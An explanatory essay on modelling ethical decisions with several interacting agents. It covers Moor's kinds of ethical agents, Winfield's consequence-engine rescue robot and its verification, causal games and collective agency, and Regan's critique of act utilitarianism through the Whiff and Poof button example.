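# Weighing ethical consequences across many interacting agents in one AI model

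## What does it mean to put several decision-makers into one ethical model?

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines a way of making ethical choices, whereas most other work in AI ethics concerns how people ought to build and use machines. The name dates from 1987, and the field grew faster after a symposium in 2005. A book that came out of the symposium, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson (2011), defines the aim as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving ethical dilemmas, so that they can act responsibly when making their own decisions. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a review of the field's literature, adopts that definition.

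In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they contain. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose acts do good or harm, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about many kinds of situations, works out what to do, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

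Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research because full agents might never exist and stopping at implicit ones would be "to be content with too little". *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), an earlier version of the argument, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield considers the step from impact to implicit agents fairly small, the step from implicit to explicit agents much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents huge.

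Some philosophers doubt that the project is coherent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the problem as a dilemma. On a weak reading, a machine "has an ethics" without any reflection, which is less than people normally mean by the phrase. On a strong reading, the machine must be a moral agent, and perhaps no such machine exists. Moor replied to such worries that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information and processes it well, and that ethical decisions might be similar. The analogy is weaker than it looks because ethical disputes have no equivalent of the rules that determine who wins a chess game.

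A model of many decision-makers can mostly avoid this dispute because it needs only a minimal definition of agency. A decision-maker, or agent, is a person, robot or program whose choice helps determine the outcome. Whether a robot can also deserve blame is a separate question. Moor thought that people could hold a robot causally responsible for harm and then repair it.

### One decision-maker or several

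An affected party is anyone whose gain or loss counts in the evaluation, whether or not they choose anything. Most ethical choices have several affected parties, but that alone does not make them multi-agent problems. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley case, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it onto either of two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. All six workers are affected parties, but only the driver chooses, and that choice determines the result.

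Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the greatest net good for everyone affected, reduces such a case to arithmetic. For each available act, the program multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then adds up the products. The right act is the one with the highest sum. The same method works for thousands of people, because each act has its own consequences, or its own range of possible consequences.

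When a model has several decision-makers, the result depends on their joint action, which consists of one choice by each of them, so a single act no longer has a result of its own.

The two cases are easy to confuse, partly because words like "multi-agent" and "collective" fit both. *Background knowledge and State of the Art* quotes Murukannaiah and colleagues (2020), who call ethics "inherently a multiagent concern", made up of one party's concern for another and a notion of justice. A lone driver who cares about six workers would fit that description. Their own framework is more precise because it separates principals, who make decisions in a system, from stakeholders, who have interests in it but may decide nothing.

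*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 survey by Yu, Shen and colleagues, has a similar ambiguity in its category for collective ethical decisions. The category includes a voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built on the Moral Machine, an online project in which members of the public judged dilemmas facing malfunctioning self-driving cars. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences, merges the models into one, and uses the result to pick an outcome. Combining many people's views on what a car should do does not by itself represent a second car whose driver is choosing at the same moment.

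A model that does cover several decision-makers has four tasks:

1. Predict the result of each joint action. One tool for this is the causal game, a diagram of choices, chance events and payoffs.
2. Value that result for each affected party.
3. Combine those values into one verdict on the joint action, for which there are several competing rules.
4. Assign responsibility for the result among the decision-makers.

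The utilitarian program above already does the first three in a simpler form. The fourth hardly arises, because one decision-maker made the only choice.

### Two robots and a resident

In an invented example, delivery robots A and B work the same street, and each must choose Slow or Fast without knowing the other's choice. Speed saves time, but a fast robot forces a slow one to yield, and two fast robots get in each other's way. Resident C lives on the street and prefers it quiet and safe. Numbers called payoffs measure how good each result is for each party.

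| Joint action | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Only A fast | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Only B fast | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Both fast | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Game theorists call such a description a strategic game. It lists the players (the decision-makers), the choices open to each, and the payoff to each player from every combination of choices. A textbook game would leave out the column for C because C has no choice to make, but an ethical model must include it.

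Suppose first that each robot is selfish, meaning that its program maximises only its own payoff. If B goes slow, A gets 4 by going slow and 6 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slow and 2 by going fast. A choice is dominant if it gives a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. Fast is therefore dominant for A, and because the robots' payoffs are symmetrical, it is dominant for B too.

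Both robots therefore go fast, and each gets 2. This joint action is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no decision-maker would gain by changing only their own choice. A robot that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. The table has no other equilibrium, because in each of the other three rows a slow robot would gain by speeding up.

Yet if both robots were slow, they would be better off, with 4 each, and C would go from 0 to 5. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The street is thus a social dilemma, because each robot does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if both do. Considering only the robots' payoffs, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

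The Pareto test leaves many comparisons undecided. Moving from "only A fast" to "both slow" gives B three more units and C two more, but A loses two, so the move is not a Pareto improvement. Anyone who still wants to call it an improvement needs a way to weigh A's loss against the gains to B and C.

The simplest way to combine the payoffs is to add them up, provided that a unit means the same for each party. If B goes slow, the total is 13 if A goes slow and 10 if A goes fast. If B goes fast, the totals are 10 and 4. A robot programmed to maximise the total therefore chooses Slow whatever B does, so it does not need to predict B. If B has the same program, both robots go slow and each gets 4, twice what each robot in the selfish pair got.

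The payoffs are the same, and only the number that the program maximises has changed. If A makes this change alone and B stays selfish, A gets 1 while B gets 6. The total is still better than 4, but A's owner may reasonably ask why A should lose out.

The result also depends on whose payoffs are added up. Suppose A's designer, thinking of bystanders, has A maximise its own payoff plus C's, leaving out B's. When B goes slow, A then scores 9 whether it goes slow (4 + 5) or fast (6 + 3), so it has no reason to prefer either. Counting the loss to B from A going fast would have made going slow the better choice. A designer who thinks of ethics as kindness to bystanders can overlook that decision-makers are usually affected too.

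If the two robots could bargain and make a binding agreement, they would have good reason to settle on Slow. C would benefit, but only because C's interests happen to match theirs. In a street where fast robots did not obstruct each other, they might agree to speed. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) treats this as an open research problem for systems that negotiate ethical trade-offs while running, such as a monitoring drone that has to balance accuracy against privacy and ecological impact. Nobody has yet established how such a negotiation can include indirectly affected parties without becoming too slow to use.

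### Can the other robot count as part of the environment?

One could object that none of this needs a special kind of model. To A, B is just a part of the environment that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, defends this treatment. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which one agent acts and the environment then changes with known probabilities. It argues that whether other actors follow a sophisticated plan or chance makes no difference to an individual agent, as long as those probabilities are accurate.

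The argument holds for a single day on the street. Let q be the probability that B goes fast. A selfish A gains 2 − q on average by going fast, and a total-maximising A raises the expected total by 3 + 3q by going slow. Both amounts are positive for every possible q, so neither version of A needs information about B's reasons.

But accuracy is hard to achieve. Suppose the robots meet every day and B copies whatever A did the day before. If A is selfish and treats q as fixed, it will go fast every day, because that always looks better by at least one unit, and after the first day it will get 2 each time. Had it gone slow every day, it would have averaged close to 4. The thesis's argument still holds here if A's model includes A's previous act and B's rule, because the probabilities are then accurate. So the single-agent treatment is not wrong in principle, but getting the probabilities right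 may require a model of how B decides, which is more or less what a multi-agent model supplies.

The treatment does not help with the fourth task. When both robots go fast and C is left with 0, either robot could have raised C's payoff to 3 by slowing down alone, and neither had C's loss as its goal. A model with one agent and an environment can assign responsibility only to that agent. The thesis works within this limit and does not cover the assignment of responsibility to large groups, known as the problem of many hands, or responsibility voids, in which a group should answer for an outcome that no individual member intended.

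### How much of the field assumes a single agent

Surveys suggest that the single-agent assumption has been common, though the figures are only rough evidence. In December 2018, Yu and colleagues noted that the previous survey of technical approaches, from 2006, had covered only single-agent decision-making. Their table lists eight works on individual ethical decisions and five on collective ones, but this division does not match the one drawn here. One of the eight "individual" works, by Cointe and colleagues, lets an agent judge the conduct of other agents, with full, partial or no information about what those agents know. Another proposes representing dilemmas as game trees. The five "collective" works include the voting system described above.

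In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) asked whether a system assesses one agent's point of view or assumes several agents with differing goals and capabilities. In a small, hand-picked sample of ten implementations, Nallur marked four as single-agent, two as handling single agents in turn, and four as multi-agent, so six of the ten take up one point of view at a time. One of the four single-agent systems is a robot that predicts what its acts will do to a human nearby, so considering effects on others was evidently not enough to count as multi-agent.

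*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a larger survey, classified 49 papers describing 48 machines by ethical theory, implementation approach and technology. It did not record whether each machine models one agent or several, so it gives no count of either kind. This omission may be a sign that the distinction mattered little to the field at the time.

There are signs of a shift since then. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a recent move in agent research from single agents to systems of many. It contrasts micro ethics, which concerns how a single agent makes decisions, with macro ethics, which concerns how a whole system of people and machines is governed. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (July 2024), reviewed work published before January 2024 on agents that learn from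 rewards and penalties. Seven of the 35 entries in their table of test problems concern the fair sharing of resources, and they found this the only family of examples taken up to any real extent across the literature. Typical cases are foraging games in which agents can share or steal, and the division of water among communities.

The reviewers chose not to count multi-agent work separately, so those seven entries don't measure how much of it the review covers. They also give the number of papers reviewed as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so even a rough percentage would be unreliable. Research teams rarely used the same test problems, and they generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics, so it remains unclear how one way of weighing several parties' interests performs against another.

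## How can a machine predict the results of its acts when others act too?

Prediction is easiest when everyone else follows a fixed rule. A machine can then treat another decision-maker much like a rolling ball. It estimates where the other is heading, tries out its own possible acts against that course, and compares the results. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that worked this way. Its simulator, called a consequence engine, predicted how each possible next act would affect the robot and others nearby.

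### A robot that simulates its next move

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot on its own. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of everything that moves. The engine simulates each candidate act, and an evaluator converts the predicted results into danger scores. A final layer of logic uses the scores to decide which acts the controller should favour.

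Winfield and colleagues explained the logic with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible acts. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot steers clear, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Neither avoids the hole |
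| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The two bump into each other at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot stops short, human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the acts that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the act that is least dangerous for the human. In the table that act is "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the human to stop the fall.

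In a talk looking back on the work, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) also describes "ahead right" as the act with the lowest combined score. The four totals in this table are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so this is true here, but choosing the lowest total is a different rule from putting the human first. If the collision scored 7 for the robot instead of 4, the total for "ahead right" would be 11. Choosing the lowest total would then leave the human to fall, whereas the human-first rule would still choose the collision.

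In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human and drove straight at a virtual hole, 60 cm square, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. Only the rescuing robot could detect the hole. The rescuer's own computer was too weak to run the simulator, so a laptop ran it over a wireless link, at about 600 times real speed. The engine restarted every half second, which allowed about 300 seconds of simulated time. Since it looked ten seconds ahead, it could test about 30 acts, each a move to one point on a grid around the hole and the rescuer's goal. A formula replaced the hand-written scores. It favoured moves towards the rescuer's goal and, more strongly, moves towards any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger.

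When alone, the rescuer avoided the hole in every run, and when one proxy human was present, it rescued the proxy in every run. It did this by driving into the proxy's path, which triggered the proxy's collision-avoidance routine and turned the proxy away from the hole. The engine's forecast crudely assumed that the proxy would continue in a straight line at its current speed. The proxy did not move exactly this way, but each new forecast started from freshly measured positions, so the error shrank as the rescuer came closer.

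The researchers then added a second proxy and started both at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports the results of 33 runs in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The rescuer saved one proxy in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

The videos showed that the rescuer had enough time to save one proxy even in the runs where it saved neither. It would start towards one, turn towards the other, and arrive too late for both. Winfield calls this dithering. It happened because the scoring gave neither proxy priority and the engine did not store its last decision. Starting afresh every half second had corrected the forecasts when there was one proxy, but with two it let the robot reverse its choice repeatedly. The successes were largely luck, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes made one proxy appear to be in danger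 first, and the rescuer then had a single target.

A tie-breaking rule, even a coin toss, would probably have helped, as long as the robot kept to the result. The team left one out partly to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose such a rule. That second reason is a good one for not ranking people with unequal claims, but a weaker one for leaving a tie unbroken, since almost any rule is better than losing both.

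Winfield's team later ran tests with small humanoid robots called NAO. In 2025, Winfield still knew of no ethical robot in real-world use.

### Proving that the rule works

An experiment samples some of the ways events can unfold. Model checking, a method from computer science, explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could handle it. They replaced the arena with a 25-square grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

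They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that if it registered that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. A second tool, which calculates probabilities, found that human 1 never fell and that human 2 fell with probability 0.71875.

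That last number is weak evidence about real robots. It is high because the simulated robot always began by moving to a far corner, which put the hole between it and human 2. This opening move also made the proof about rescues easier, because whenever both humans were in danger at once, the robot had no safe path to human 2. It therefore never had to choose between two people it could save, the situation that had caused the dithering.

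In a further check without the grid, Dennis and colleagues gave the engine four abstract acts and let the model checker attach every combination of four bad outcomes to them: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, and robot in a collision. They proved that the engine selects an act that puts a human in the hole only if every other act would do the same. It selects an act that puts the robot in the hole only if every other act would put the robot or a human in the hole or involve a human in a collision.

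This result is more general than any number of arena runs because it doesn't depend on one layout. But it covers only the choice the engine makes from its predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will be safe, the human can still fall even if the engine follows its rule perfectly.

Dennis and colleagues noted other limits. The strict order of priority doesn't allow a robot to come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. An outcome counts as equally bad in every context. The engine evaluates one act at a time, so it cannot detect that an act will leave only unethical options later.

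### From fixed rules to choices

The proxy humans made no predictions of their own. If they had carried consequence engines too, the rescuer would have had to simulate a proxy's engine to predict what the proxy would do, and that engine would have been simulating the rescuer's engine, and so on without end. Game theorists avoid this regress by looking for a set of policies in which each decision-maker's policy is the best reply to the others'. This requires a model that contains everyone's choices at once.

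One such model is the multi-agent influence diagram, which Koller and Milch developed to represent and solve games efficiently. It consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A chance node stands for something no agent controls, such as the weather. The probability of each of its values depends on the values of the nodes that point to it. A decision node stands for one agent's choice, and a utility node holds one agent's payoff.

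An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value at the other end before choosing. If there is no arrow, the agent must choose without knowing that value.

Chance nodes come with probabilities, but decision nodes have none until the agents adopt policies. A policy gives the probability of each choice for everything that the agent might observe. It may be as simple as "always go fast". Once every agent has a policy, the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor per node:

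Pr(course of events) = product of Pr(v | parents of v) over chance and utility nodes × product of π(d | parents of d) over decision nodes

Here π is the policy that governs decision d, and the parents of a node are the nodes that point to it. An agent's expected payoff is its average payoff over all courses of events. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each policy is a best reply to the others.

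An influence diagram is enough to predict what to expect given an observation, but it may not be enough to work out the effects of an intervention, in which someone outside the system forces a variable to take a certain value. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the arrows in a causal game to run from causes to effects.

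A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. Answering it requires a structural causal model, in which an equation sets each variable's value from its parents and a background variable. All the randomness comes from the background variables. Hammond and colleagues call a causal game with such equations a structural causal game. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already arranged prediction, intervention and counterfactuals in a hierarchy for models without strategic agents, and Hammond and colleagues extend it to games.

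### Three questions about the delivery robots

The street with two delivery robots is a small causal game. Robots A and B each have a decision node with two options, Slow and Fast. No arrow joins the two nodes, because neither robot knows the other's choice. To add chance, suppose that A's battery is weak on one morning in four and that A then goes slow whatever it has chosen. Neither robot knows in advance whether the battery is weak.

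In the equations, A's speed is fast if A chose Fast and the battery is good, and slow otherwise. B's speed is whatever B chose. As in the earlier table, the two speeds determine the payoffs to A, B and the resident C, who has no decision node.

Fast is still dominant for both selfish robots, so the game has one equilibrium, and each question about it has one answer.

We can first predict what C gets on average. On three mornings in four, both robots go fast and C gets 0. On the fourth, only B goes fast and C gets 3, so the average is 0.75.

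Now suppose a technician forces B to go slow. C gets 3 on the mornings when A goes fast and 5 on the mornings when A's battery is weak, so C's average rises to 3.5. Past observations could not have supplied this answer directly, because B never goes slow under the equilibrium policies.

For the counterfactual, suppose that C got 0 this morning. What would C have got if B had gone slow? The first step is to infer the background conditions from what happened. C gets 0 only if both robots go fast, so A's battery must have been good. The next step is to set B's speed to slow and leave the battery as it was. The equations give "only A fast", so C would have got 3.

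The answer is 3 rather than 3.5 because the observation has ruled out a weak battery. The counterfactual figure is needed to know how much B's speed made C worse off on this morning, and such figures will matter for dividing blame.

Counterfactuals are harder to work out in a game with several equilibria, because the agents might have settled on a different one in the imagined world. Hammond and colleagues usually recalculate every policy from scratch after a change to one of them. They also describe an alternative that keeps as many of the actual policies as possible. This alternative makes better use of what the observer knows but takes more work.

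### Do the others know about the intervention?

On the street, A goes fast whether or not it learns that the technician has slowed B. In many games, however, an agent that learns of an intervention in time will change its policy. Hammond and colleagues therefore add a node for each policy, with arrows from everything the agent considers when adopting it. An intervention that the agents learn about beforehand changes one of these policy nodes, and its effects can spread to the other policies. If they learn of it too late, it changes only an ordinary node, and every agent keeps its policy.

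Their example of two warehouse robots shows how much this can matter. Robot one fills orders, quickly or slowly, and when it moves quickly it breaks something one time in three. Robot two sees how robot one moves and then decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs any breakage but has an even chance of blocking robot one's order. The rewards that Hammond and colleagues chose give these average payoffs, with robot one's first:

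| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Robot one quick | 1.5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Robot two does better by patrolling if robot one goes quickly (5 versus 4) and by not patrolling if robot one goes slowly (6 versus 5). If robot one expects this, it goes slowly, because it values that at 2 and going quickly at 1.5. Nothing breaks, and robot two never patrols.

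Suppose a manager now disables the patrols. Robot two was not patrolling anyway, so the change is harmless if robot one does not learn of it. But if robot one learns of it before choosing, going quickly is worth 4 and going slowly only 2. Robot one then speeds up and breaks something on a third of its orders, and robot two's payoff falls from 6 to 4.

A prediction based on past behaviour would miss this, because the patrols affected robot one without ever taking place. The same may be true of a public rule, since people usually know about it before they act. Anyone forecasting the rule's effects therefore has to work out how their choices will change, as well as its direct consequences.

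### From causes to strategies

Causal games predict what agents will choose if each pursues its own payoff. Logicians use concurrent game structures to study what a group of agents can bring about, regardless of what its members prefer. These structures are maps of possible states. In each state, all the agents move at once, and the combination of moves determines the next state.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives a procedure for building such a structure from a structural causal model. The modeller marks which variables are agents' choices. Each value of such a variable becomes a possible move, and making the move counts as an intervention on the variable. The model's equations determine the values of the environment variables. Agents whose variables depend on other agents' variables move after those agents.

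The paper's example is a car with three agents: a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. In the equations, the driver brakes only when there is an obstacle and the driver is paying attention. The detector sends a signal whenever there is an obstacle, and the assistant brakes if it receives a signal or the driver brakes. A collision happens if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. The driver and the detector move in the first round, and the assistant moves in the second. Each agent has two possible moves, so there is one starting state, four states after the first round and eight after the second.

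Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. The detector sends its signal, the assistant brakes, and the car does not crash. Without the signal, the assistant would have driven on and crashed the car. The signal is therefore a cause of the safe outcome. In the game structure, the same fact appears as a strategy the detector has for bringing about a collision, which is to send no signal.

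Kerkhove and colleagues generalise this match. Their main result is that a group's choices caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy for bringing about the opposite, provided that all other agents act as the causal model prescribes. This links defining responsibility by what a group caused to defining it by what the group could have prevented.

The proviso relies on the same assumption as the 2014 robot, that everyone else follows a fixed rule. An assistant that checked a silent detector against its own camera would defeat the detector's strategy. The structure also has no payoffs, so it shows what a group can do but doesn't predict what it will do. Kerkhove and colleagues say one could add payoffs, but they leave this for other work.

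### When do several agents count as one?

Every model so far begins with a list of decision-makers, but it is not always clear who belongs on the list. A country might appear as one agent or as millions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on prediction. A group counts as one agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts how it behaves. The prediction must also hold under interventions, which means that changing the detailed model and then simplifying it should give the same result as making the corresponding change in the simplified model.

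Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to a common design for learning programs that has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an act, and the critic predicts the reward it will earn. The actor's payoff is the predicted reward, and the critic's depends on how accurate the prediction is. Neither part has the real reward as its goal, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a problem with a single step, a model with one agent maximising the real reward is a valid simplification of the pair. An earlier test, applied to each part separately, had suggested that neither had an incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward.

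They also ran a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighed the benefits of their own country's pollution against its drawbacks and the harm from total world pollution. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels using a model with only five agents, one per country. They compared these predictions with a baseline forecast that ignored the change in preferences.

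| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

A country behaved much like a single agent under both the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, where voters report how much they value each option and pay for the effect of their votes on others, and the median vote, where the middle preference wins. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the five-agent model did worse than the baseline. So whether a group counts as an agent can depend on how its members reach decisions as well as on what they want.

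In this proof of concept, Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately chose simplicity over realism. They gave the citizens' and countries' payoffs the same mathematical form, which probably helped the simplification fit. The selfish delivery robots show how a group can fail such a test. They don't behave like one agent that maximises their joint payoff, because such an agent would make both go slow.

Even where the simplification works, it merges only the decision-makers, and the 1,000 citizens are still affected separately. A payoff function that predicts a country's votes may not measure how well its people are doing. An ethical evaluation that used it to measure their welfare could overlook a minority that loses every vote.

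### Which equilibrium, and whose numbers?

A causal game with several equilibria gives a set of answers to a question instead of one. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who may go to university before applying for a job. The firm wants hard workers but sees only whether the applicant has a degree. The game has three kinds of equilibrium, in which the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5. Learning that the worker went to university rules out only the first kind, so the expected payoff could still be 4 or 3.5.

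When a game has several equilibria, one can ask what holds in all of them, report the best and worst cases, give each a probability, or exclude some as unreasonable. The warehouse game has another equilibrium, in which robot two patrols no matter what robot one does, so robot one goes quickly. This equilibrium depends on a threat that robot two would have no reason to carry out, because patrolling after a slow move would lower its own payoff from 6 to 5. Game theorists often require each policy to be the best reply from every point in the game onwards, which removes this equilibrium.

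Such requirements can leave more than one answer. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a game of deterrence in which a defender decides whether it would really retaliate and an opponent decides whether to attack. The game has two equilibria without randomisation: real retaliation with no attack, and a bluff with an attack. The defender gets 1 in the first and −1 in the second, and the opponent gets the reverse. If each side acts on the equilibrium it prefers, the attack meets real retaliation and both get −1,000. A model that lists both equilibria without predicting which will occur omits the information an ethical evaluation most needs.

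Vonk and colleagues point out that every kind of game requires the modeller to find out the players' preferences, which is demanding, and that practical uses of causal game theory remain limited. Observation alone is not enough because, as Jørgensen and colleagues note, behaviour does not generally determine the payoffs behind it. In the extreme case, any behaviour would be rational for an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

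Winfield and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the scores in their table (0, 4 and 10) themselves. In the delivery street example, someone could at least check the payoffs to A and B against the robots' programs. C makes no choice in the model, so C's behaviour there can't show how bad a noisy street is, and someone would have to ask C or decide on C's behalf.

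## If each agent does what is best given the others, is the result best?

The result is not always the best one, even if the agents share one goal and predict each other perfectly. On the delivery street, two robots that each maximised the total reached the best result only because going slow raised the total whatever the other robot did. The result can fall short when the best choice for one agent depends on what the other chooses.

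The standard example comes from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button they can push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of each result for the world as a whole, so the two agree on which results are better.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
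| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Given that Poof doesn't push, Whiff would have lowered the value from 6 to 0 by pushing, so Whiff has done the best act available. The same is true of Poof. Yet the value would have been 4 units higher if both had pushed.

Act utilitarianism judges each person's act by its consequences in the circumstances, which for Regan include what everyone else does. By this standard, Whiff and Poof both act rightly if both push, and also if neither does. Both joint actions are Nash equilibria, and Regan calls the theory indeterminate because it gives no reason to prefer the better one.

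Better motives would not help. *Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward, 2023) starts from the view that what matters is that the world gets better, and that it would be self-important to care about being the one who improves it. Whiff and Poof could both hold this view and still end up with 6.

Regan argues that people want two guarantees from a moral theory. The first is that any individual who follows it produces the best result possible given what others do. The second is that if everyone follows it, they produce the best result they could achieve together. Act utilitarianism gives only the first. It never forbids the best joint action, because if one person could raise the total by changing alone, that joint action would not have been the best. But it can also permit worse joint actions.

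Regan credits Allan Gibbard with an essentially identical example in a 1965 paper, *Rule-Utilitarianism: Merely an Illusory Alternative?* The title asks whether following the best rules differs in substance from choosing the best acts one by one. The example is relevant because everyone can choose the best act and still miss the result that a good rule would have produced. Game theorists now call the game Hi-Lo, Michael Bacharach's name for it. Regan thought that paying taxes and saving resources during a shortage often have the same structure.

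### Why clear thinking is not enough

Many people feel that Whiff and Poof would obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act utilitarianism this way, arguing that rational, well-meaning agents who know this about each other will choose the acts that lead to the highest value. Regan grants that they should obviously both push, but he argues that act utilitarianism cannot be what makes it obvious, because both satisfy it when neither pushes.

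Another suggestion is that Whiff, knowing nothing about Poof, should treat Poof's two choices as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing 3, so Whiff pushes, and Poof does the same. But Regan shows that this works only because of the particular numbers in the example. Suppose that Whiff pushing alone were worth 5 instead of 0. Whiff would still push (7.5 against 3), but Poof would not (5 against 5.5). They would end up with 5, less than they would get if neither pushed.

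Talking does not guarantee that both people will push. If they agree to push, each should keep the agreement if the other does and break it if the other does. So both satisfy act utilitarianism whether they both keep the agreement or both break it. An agreement is useful only if it leads each to expect the other to push, and Regan argues that nothing in act utilitarianism ensures this. If the same two people faced the buttons once before and neither pushed, that experience could outweigh the agreement as evidence of what the other will do.

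Letting Poof see Whiff's choice before choosing would solve the problem, because Whiff could then rely on Poof to match it, and would push. In a causal game, this means adding an information link from Whiff's decision to Poof's. Some defences of act utilitarianism rely on the same reasoning ("if I push, Poof will respond by pushing"), even though Poof cannot respond in the original example.

Regan wanted a theory that would work however many people followed it. He calls a theory adaptable if its followers always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies which act each agent should do. In the buttons example, if Poof does not push, an adaptable theory must require Whiff not to push, because pushing would bring the value down to 0. If Whiff does not push, it must require the same of Poof. So when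 neither pushes, both have followed the theory, but the result is still 6 and they could have done better together.

### Finding out who will cooperate

Regan's own proposal, cooperative utilitarianism, also asks for a way of deciding. Each agent should take five steps:

1. Be ready to join with others in producing the best result.
2. Work out which other agents are also ready, understand the situation, and have correctly identified who else is ready.
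3. Work out how everyone else will behave.
4. Find the best joint plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour.
5. Do one's own part in the plan.

If Whiff and Poof both take these steps correctly, they recognise each other, find that the best plan is for both to push, and get 10. If Poof is selfish and does not push, Whiff has nobody to cooperate with and, as a group of one, does best by not pushing, which gives 6. In both cases the people who follow the theory get the best result open to them.

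Cooperation in Regan's sense depends on motives and beliefs as well as acts. If Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and each wrongly believes that pushing serves their own interests, they both push and get 10 without cooperating. Similarly, two robots that do well together in a trial may have done so for reasons that will not hold in the next one.

### Rules, teams and joint changes

Rule utilitarianism judges acts by whether they conform to the best rules. In its simplest form, it requires each agent to do their part in the joint action that would be best if everyone took part. If Whiff and Poof both comply, they both push and get 10. But the requirement has no exceptions, so Whiff must push even if Poof doesn't, and the result is then 0.

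Regan shows that writing exceptions into the rules is harder than it looks. "Push if the other pushes, and otherwise don't" is just act utilitarianism for this case, and both people can obey it by not pushing. Two other sets of rules reveal a different problem. Under the first, both people push no matter what. Under the second, Poof pushes no matter what, and Whiff pushes only if Poof does. Both sets produce 10 if everyone obeys, so a test that assumes full obedience cannot rank them. But if Poof disobeys, the first set leads to 0 and the second to 6.

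The economist John Harsanyi's version of rule utilitarianism avoids this difficulty by not assuming that everyone obeys. In his account, a rule utilitarian picks the strategy that would be best if all rule utilitarians used it, and takes other people's behaviour as given. Whiff and Poof therefore both push if Poof is also a rule utilitarian, but Whiff does not push if Poof is known never to push.

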